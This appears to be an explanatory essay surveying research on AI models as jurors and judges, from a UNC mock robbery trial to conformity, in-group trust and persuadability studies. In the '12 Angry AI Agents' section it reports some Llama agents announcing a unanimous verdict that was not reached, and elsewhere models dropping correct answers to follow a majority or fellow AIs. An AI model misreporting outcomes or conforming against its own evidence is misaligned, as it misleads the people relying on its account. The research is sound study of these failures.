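In October 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as the jury in a mock robbery trial at the University of North Carolina. Law students played the lawyers and witnesses without a script, and software transcribed their words for the chatbots in real time.

UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes the case. The defendant, Henry Justus, was a Black 17-year-old at a mostly non-Black school. A younger white student testified that Justus stood behind him with a menacing stare while another Black student demanded money, and that he might have run away if Justus had not been there. Justus said that he never moved towards the victim and knew nothing about the robbery. The jury had to decide whether Justus had meant to help with the robbery or had merely been present.

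ChatGPT initially leaned towards conviction because the victim had identified Justus immediately and consistently. Claude favoured acquittal, arguing that being present and having an intimidating build did not prove shared intent. Grok was undecided. After several rounds of discussion, ChatGPT called the evidence of intent ambiguous, Grok called it speculation, and all three voted not guilty.

Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed and presided over the mock trial, had defended the teenager in the real case on which it was based. The judge in that case quickly convicted the teenager, and the North Carolina Court of Appeals upheld the conviction.

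The judge and the chatbots decided on different evidence, so the two results don't show who was right. The judge saw the real witnesses, while the chatbots read a transcript of students improvising a fictional version of the case. A transcript is a poor record of how someone stood and stared, which was central to this case. The real defendant's lawyer also wrote the fictional facts, and may have unintentionally made them more favourable to the defence. The appeal doesn't settle the matter either, since appeal courts generally ask whether the evidence could support a conviction, not whether they would have convicted.

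A single run is also weak evidence about the chatbots themselves, because their answers vary between attempts. Giving them the same transcript a hundred times would show how often they acquit. Changing who speaks first would show whether ChatGPT changed its position because of Claude's argument or would have done so anyway.

Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher on the panel that discussed the trial, noticed that the models' "undecided" responses came with confidence scores of about 0.55. A juror who thinks guilt is 55% likely should vote to acquit, because the prosecution must prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. Some of the apparent change in the models' positions may therefore have come from correcting the standard of proof they applied.

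Eisha Jain, a law professor on the same panel, objected that jurors do more than apply legal tests. They draw on their own lives, and they can acquit a defendant the evidence shows is guilty if they think the case should never have come to court. Jain doubted that an AI would consider that. Kennedy also opposes AI jurors in criminal cases, but points out that most defendants take a plea bargain and never get a jury.

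### Twelve AI jurors who would not move

In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) got almost the opposite result from a larger AI jury. Twelve AI agents played the jurors from the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other 11 to acquit a young man accused of murdering his father. All 12 agents were copies of GPT-4o in some runs and of Meta's Llama 4 Scout in others.

Seventeen of the 18 runs ended in a hung jury. Each figure in the table is the average number of vote changes per run, based on three runs.

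| Instructions to the jurors | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Character and starting vote from the film | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| The same, plus a rule to weigh all evidence fairly | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Character only, no starting vote | 0.7 | 3.3 |

The exception was a Llama jury without assigned votes, which acquitted after six vote changes. At most six of its members can have favoured conviction in the first vote, so even this jury did not repeat the film's reversal of an 11-to-one vote for conviction.

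Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier training on human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. The experiment can't establish this because the two models differ in many other ways and OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-4o.

A simpler explanation is the characters the AIs were told to play. Ersoz's instructions describe one juror as "absolutely certain the boy is guilty" and another as having no interest in evidence. An AI that plays such a man well will refuse to change his mind. These personalities remained after the starting votes were removed. The chatbots in North Carolina apparently had no characters to play, and two of the three were undecided or only leaning when they began.

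Larger juries are also less likely to be unanimous. If each juror independently has a 90% chance of ending up on the same side, three jurors will be unanimous about 73% of the time and 12 jurors only 28%. Ersoz's program also declared a hung jury after three votes in a row without a change, while a human jury might have kept talking for days. The runs lasted 36 to 84 speeches, or three to seven per juror.

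A hung jury is not necessarily a failure, since the unanimity rule exists to prevent a conviction that some jurors doubt. A worse problem was that some agents, particularly Llama agents, announced a unanimous verdict that the jury had not reached. A court that used AI jurors would have to count their votes separately instead of relying on an AI foreman's report.

### How AI members respond to a majority

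Language models often give way to a majority when they have no character to defend. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested this with BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answered first alone, then after six other agents had all given the same answer. The table shows how often models got a question wrong in the group after getting it right alone.

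| Model | Others wrong | Others wrong, after being right in earlier rounds | Others right, after being wrong in earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |

The strangest result is in the last column, where the models answered wrongly 47.2% of the time on average, even though they could reach the right answer alone and everyone else in the group now gave it. Weng and colleagues interpret this as learned distrust, though the models may also have continued a pattern of wrong answers in the text they had just read. If it is distrust, an AI juror might reject a sound point because the person making it had been wrong about an earlier witness.

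When a verdict must be unanimous, a dissenter who gives in can turn a hung jury into a wrong verdict. If three AI jurors are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they agree from the start in 52% of cases, and those verdicts are right 98.5% of the time. In BenchForm, Qwen2 72B gave up a right answer 28.9% of the time and, when the others were right, corrected a wrong one 56.1% of the time. If a lone dissenter behaves the same way, the jury reaches a verdict in 76% of cases, and 95.3% of its verdicts are right. Deliberation produces many more right verdicts, but it raises wrong ones from 0.8% to 3.6% of all cases. These figures are illustrative, because BenchForm's majorities had six members and real models' errors are not independent.

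Larger models in the benchmark were generally more independent, but the newest ones still conform. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in a blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it considered plausible. It then chose from a list of words, sometimes after reading that other participants had all picked the same one.

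When other participants picked a word that the model sometimes wrote when alone, the share of trials in which the model chose that word rose by 22 percentage points with one other participant and 49 points with ten. The increase with ten ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The increase was 30 points for a word that the model had never written but that meant much the same as its favourite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. Going from five other participants to ten made little difference.

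These changes were not necessarily mistakes, because several words could fit each sentence. The pattern still suggests that AI jurors would keep their verdicts when the evidence was clear and follow one another when it was evenly balanced. Following other jurors in a close case is sensible if those jurors have judged separately, but much less so if they are all copies of the same model.

### Trusting their own kind

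The people advised by several AIs, described earlier, responded mainly to how many of the AIs agreed. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani found in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) that language models also respond to who the other participants are. They gave 12 open-weight models questions with one right answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. When these participants had no labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time. The table shows how labels changed that rate.

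| Labels | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Same model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| "Group Blue" or "Group Green" | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The models followed other AIs more than they followed unlabelled participants, but they did not follow people significantly less than unlabelled participants. The largest gap came from the colours, which had no meaning.

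A correct dissenter sometimes made models more likely to follow a wrong majority. Averaged over the three kinds of label, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time, and 21.4% of the time when one member of the other group gave the right answer. On a jury with several AIs, a human holdout who is right might therefore push an undecided AI towards the AIs that are wrong. However, this effect was smallest with the AI and human labels, and Soffer and colleagues did not let the dissenter present an argument.

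Asking the models to reason before answering halved their conformity to an unlabelled majority, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effects of group membership. A court could also hide who wrote each message. Seating models from rival companies together would probably make them less likely to adopt one another's mistakes. But the experiment tested only wrong majorities, and models may also discount a rival's correct answers.

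### Following the law and ignoring sympathy

All three chatbots in North Carolina focused on whether the prosecution had proved each legal element of the crime. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) found GPT-4o similarly strict. They repeated an experiment, based on a real war crimes appeal, that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed for human judges. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

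In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. The reverse was true for the 31 US federal judges in the earlier experiment, while law students behaved like GPT-4o. Telling the model to consider sympathy did not change this. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

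Posner and Saran argue that this counts against AI judges, because experienced judges know when a strict rule would produce an unjust result. They assume that judges depart from the rules for good reasons, but the experiment gives little evidence about whether they do, because it had only 31 judges spread over four versions of one case.

Their later study, *Silicon Formalism*, makes the assumption harder to defend. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, GPT-5 applied the correct rule every time when asked which state's law governed a car accident, while 61 federal judges did so only 52% of the time. The judges did not favour the more sympathetic party, so mercy cannot explain their departures from the rule. Some were errors, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, which reports on a 2026 lecture by Posner. Unlike GPT-5, GPT-4.1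 applied the correct rule in only half of its attempts.

An AI juror's strictness can protect a defendant. NYU Shanghai's *AI Models Show Promise in Evaluating Complex Forensic Evidence in Legal Contexts* describes an experiment in which language models, unlike human mock jurors, did not convict when the forensic evidence was inconclusive. This resembles the acquittal in North Carolina, where the chatbots found the evidence of intent too ambiguous.

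The choice of models for the jury could also affect the verdict. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, asked hundreds of people to rate from 0 to 10 how incriminating certain evidence was, then asked language models to answer as those people would. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings were 2.34 points too low on average, and Gemini 2.5's were 0.81 too high. Claude was also the first juror to favour acquittal in the North Carolina mock trial, but that may be a coincidence, since predicting other people's ratings is a different task from reaching a verdict.

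### When the better advocate wins

A strict judge can still be easy to persuade if the law is unclear. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 real appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which at least one judge had dissented. Four language models acting as advocates wrote a total of 1,200 arguments. Twenty versions of various models, some of them also used as advocates, then acted as judges, each reading the facts and one argument from each side.

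The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a judge who ignored the arguments would find for each advocate half the time. The stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was among the judges less swayed by the advocate's strength in these contests, siding with the stronger advocate 66% to 73% of the time across its settings. DeepSeek's chat model did so about 90% of the time.

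The win rates are not error rates, because a judge should be open to a better argument and these cases had no agreed right answer. They also do not show that human judges would be harder to persuade. A low rate is not always a good sign, since Suttle and Lillis found evidence that some models seemed hard to persuade because they could not tell strong arguments from weak ones.

The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports researchers' warning that an AI judge would favour whoever could afford better lawyers or a more powerful AI advocate. AI jurors could do the same. If the student defending Justus argued better than the student prosecuting him, that alone might have swayed an undecided chatbot.

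AI judges may also fail to challenge a bad argument. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Facts & Fictions*, had language models imitate US Supreme Court justices questioning lawyers. When a lawyer switched to the opponent's side partway through, the models objected less than 10% of the time. The models were playing justices in a practice session, so they may have been more deferential than a model told to decide the case. Even so, the result suggests that these models are not naturally stubborn, and that Ersoz's jurors were stubborn because their roles required it.

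### Human jurors who hear from an algorithm

An AI could influence a jury by supplying evidence or advice, without sitting on it. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) tested sentencing advice in Japan, where citizens and professional judges decide verdicts and sentences together. Participants read about a woman who had killed her husband. A judge recommended prison and an AI recommended a suspended sentence, or the other way round. Participants then gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

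Which recommendation came from the judge made no significant difference. The facts of the killing mattered far more, with an average answer of 3.43 when the husband had regularly beaten the defendant and 5.20 when he had been chronically ill and she was tired of him. A second experiment with a different killing also found no preference for the judge or the AI.

Watamura and colleagues conclude that jurors do not inherently avoid algorithmic judgments. But because the judge and the AI always disagreed, participants who gave both equal weight would produce the same result as participants who ignored both. The researchers could have distinguished these two possibilities by including a group that received no advice, or advice from only one source. They also excluded 948 of the 1,735 people in the first experiment for failing checks on whether they had read the case.

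Mock jurors seem to be influenced by an AI's assessment when they see it before judging. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness testimony. A supposed AI system assessed the first two correctly and the third incorrectly. When the assessment was wrong, participants who saw it before judging were less accurate than those who judged first. Order made much less difference to the Milan radiologists, who were experts reading images.

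In practice, officials often see the AI's answer first. Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiment on RisCanvi, a system that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see its rating before they confirm or change it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. About 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

Forensic algorithms raise a different problem, because an expert witness usually explains their results to the jury. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023) studied 569 mock jurors, some of whom heard about an algorithm for comparing firearms evidence. The jurors rated the examiner's credibility, the reliability of the comparison and the strength of the case against the defendant. These ratings can show how much an algorithm impresses jurors, but not whether they rely on it too much.

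### A jury of people and AIs

No one seems to have published an experiment in which people and AIs deliberated on a verdict as one jury. The mixed groups described earlier ranked essays, chose job candidates or agreed on descriptions of a shape. Studies have kept AI jurors apart from human ones. *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?* describes a 2025 comparison of three language models with 752 students who had judged the same sexual assault case in an earlier study. In March 2026, Reeves and Yeykelis (2026) staged a contest in Nashville between a human mock jury and a simulated AI jury. The two juries heard the same civil case but did not deliberate together. Yeykelis runs Viewpoints.ai, a human simulation company.

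An experiment could fill this gap if it used a case with a known answer. Researchers might stage a theft, film it, and build a trial from the testimony of people who saw it. Juries of six would deliberate by text, and the researchers would randomly assign each jury to one of three groups:

- six people;
- five people and an AI that they know to be an AI;
- five people and the same AI under a human name.

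Comparing the second and third groups would show how jurors react to the AI label. Comparing the first and third would show how the AI's arguments and vote affect the verdict, apart from jurors' attitudes toward machines. All members, including the AI, would vote privately before and after the discussion to show who changed their vote and in which direction. The AI would need to initially favor the wrong verdict in about half of the trials, because otherwise the experiment could measure under-reliance but not over-reliance.

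The main obstacle is the number of people needed, because each jury produces only one verdict. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in wrong verdicts from 50% to 65%, the researchers would need about 170 juries in each group, or some 2,700 people, for the trials in which the AI is wrong. They would need about as many again for the trials in which the AI is right.
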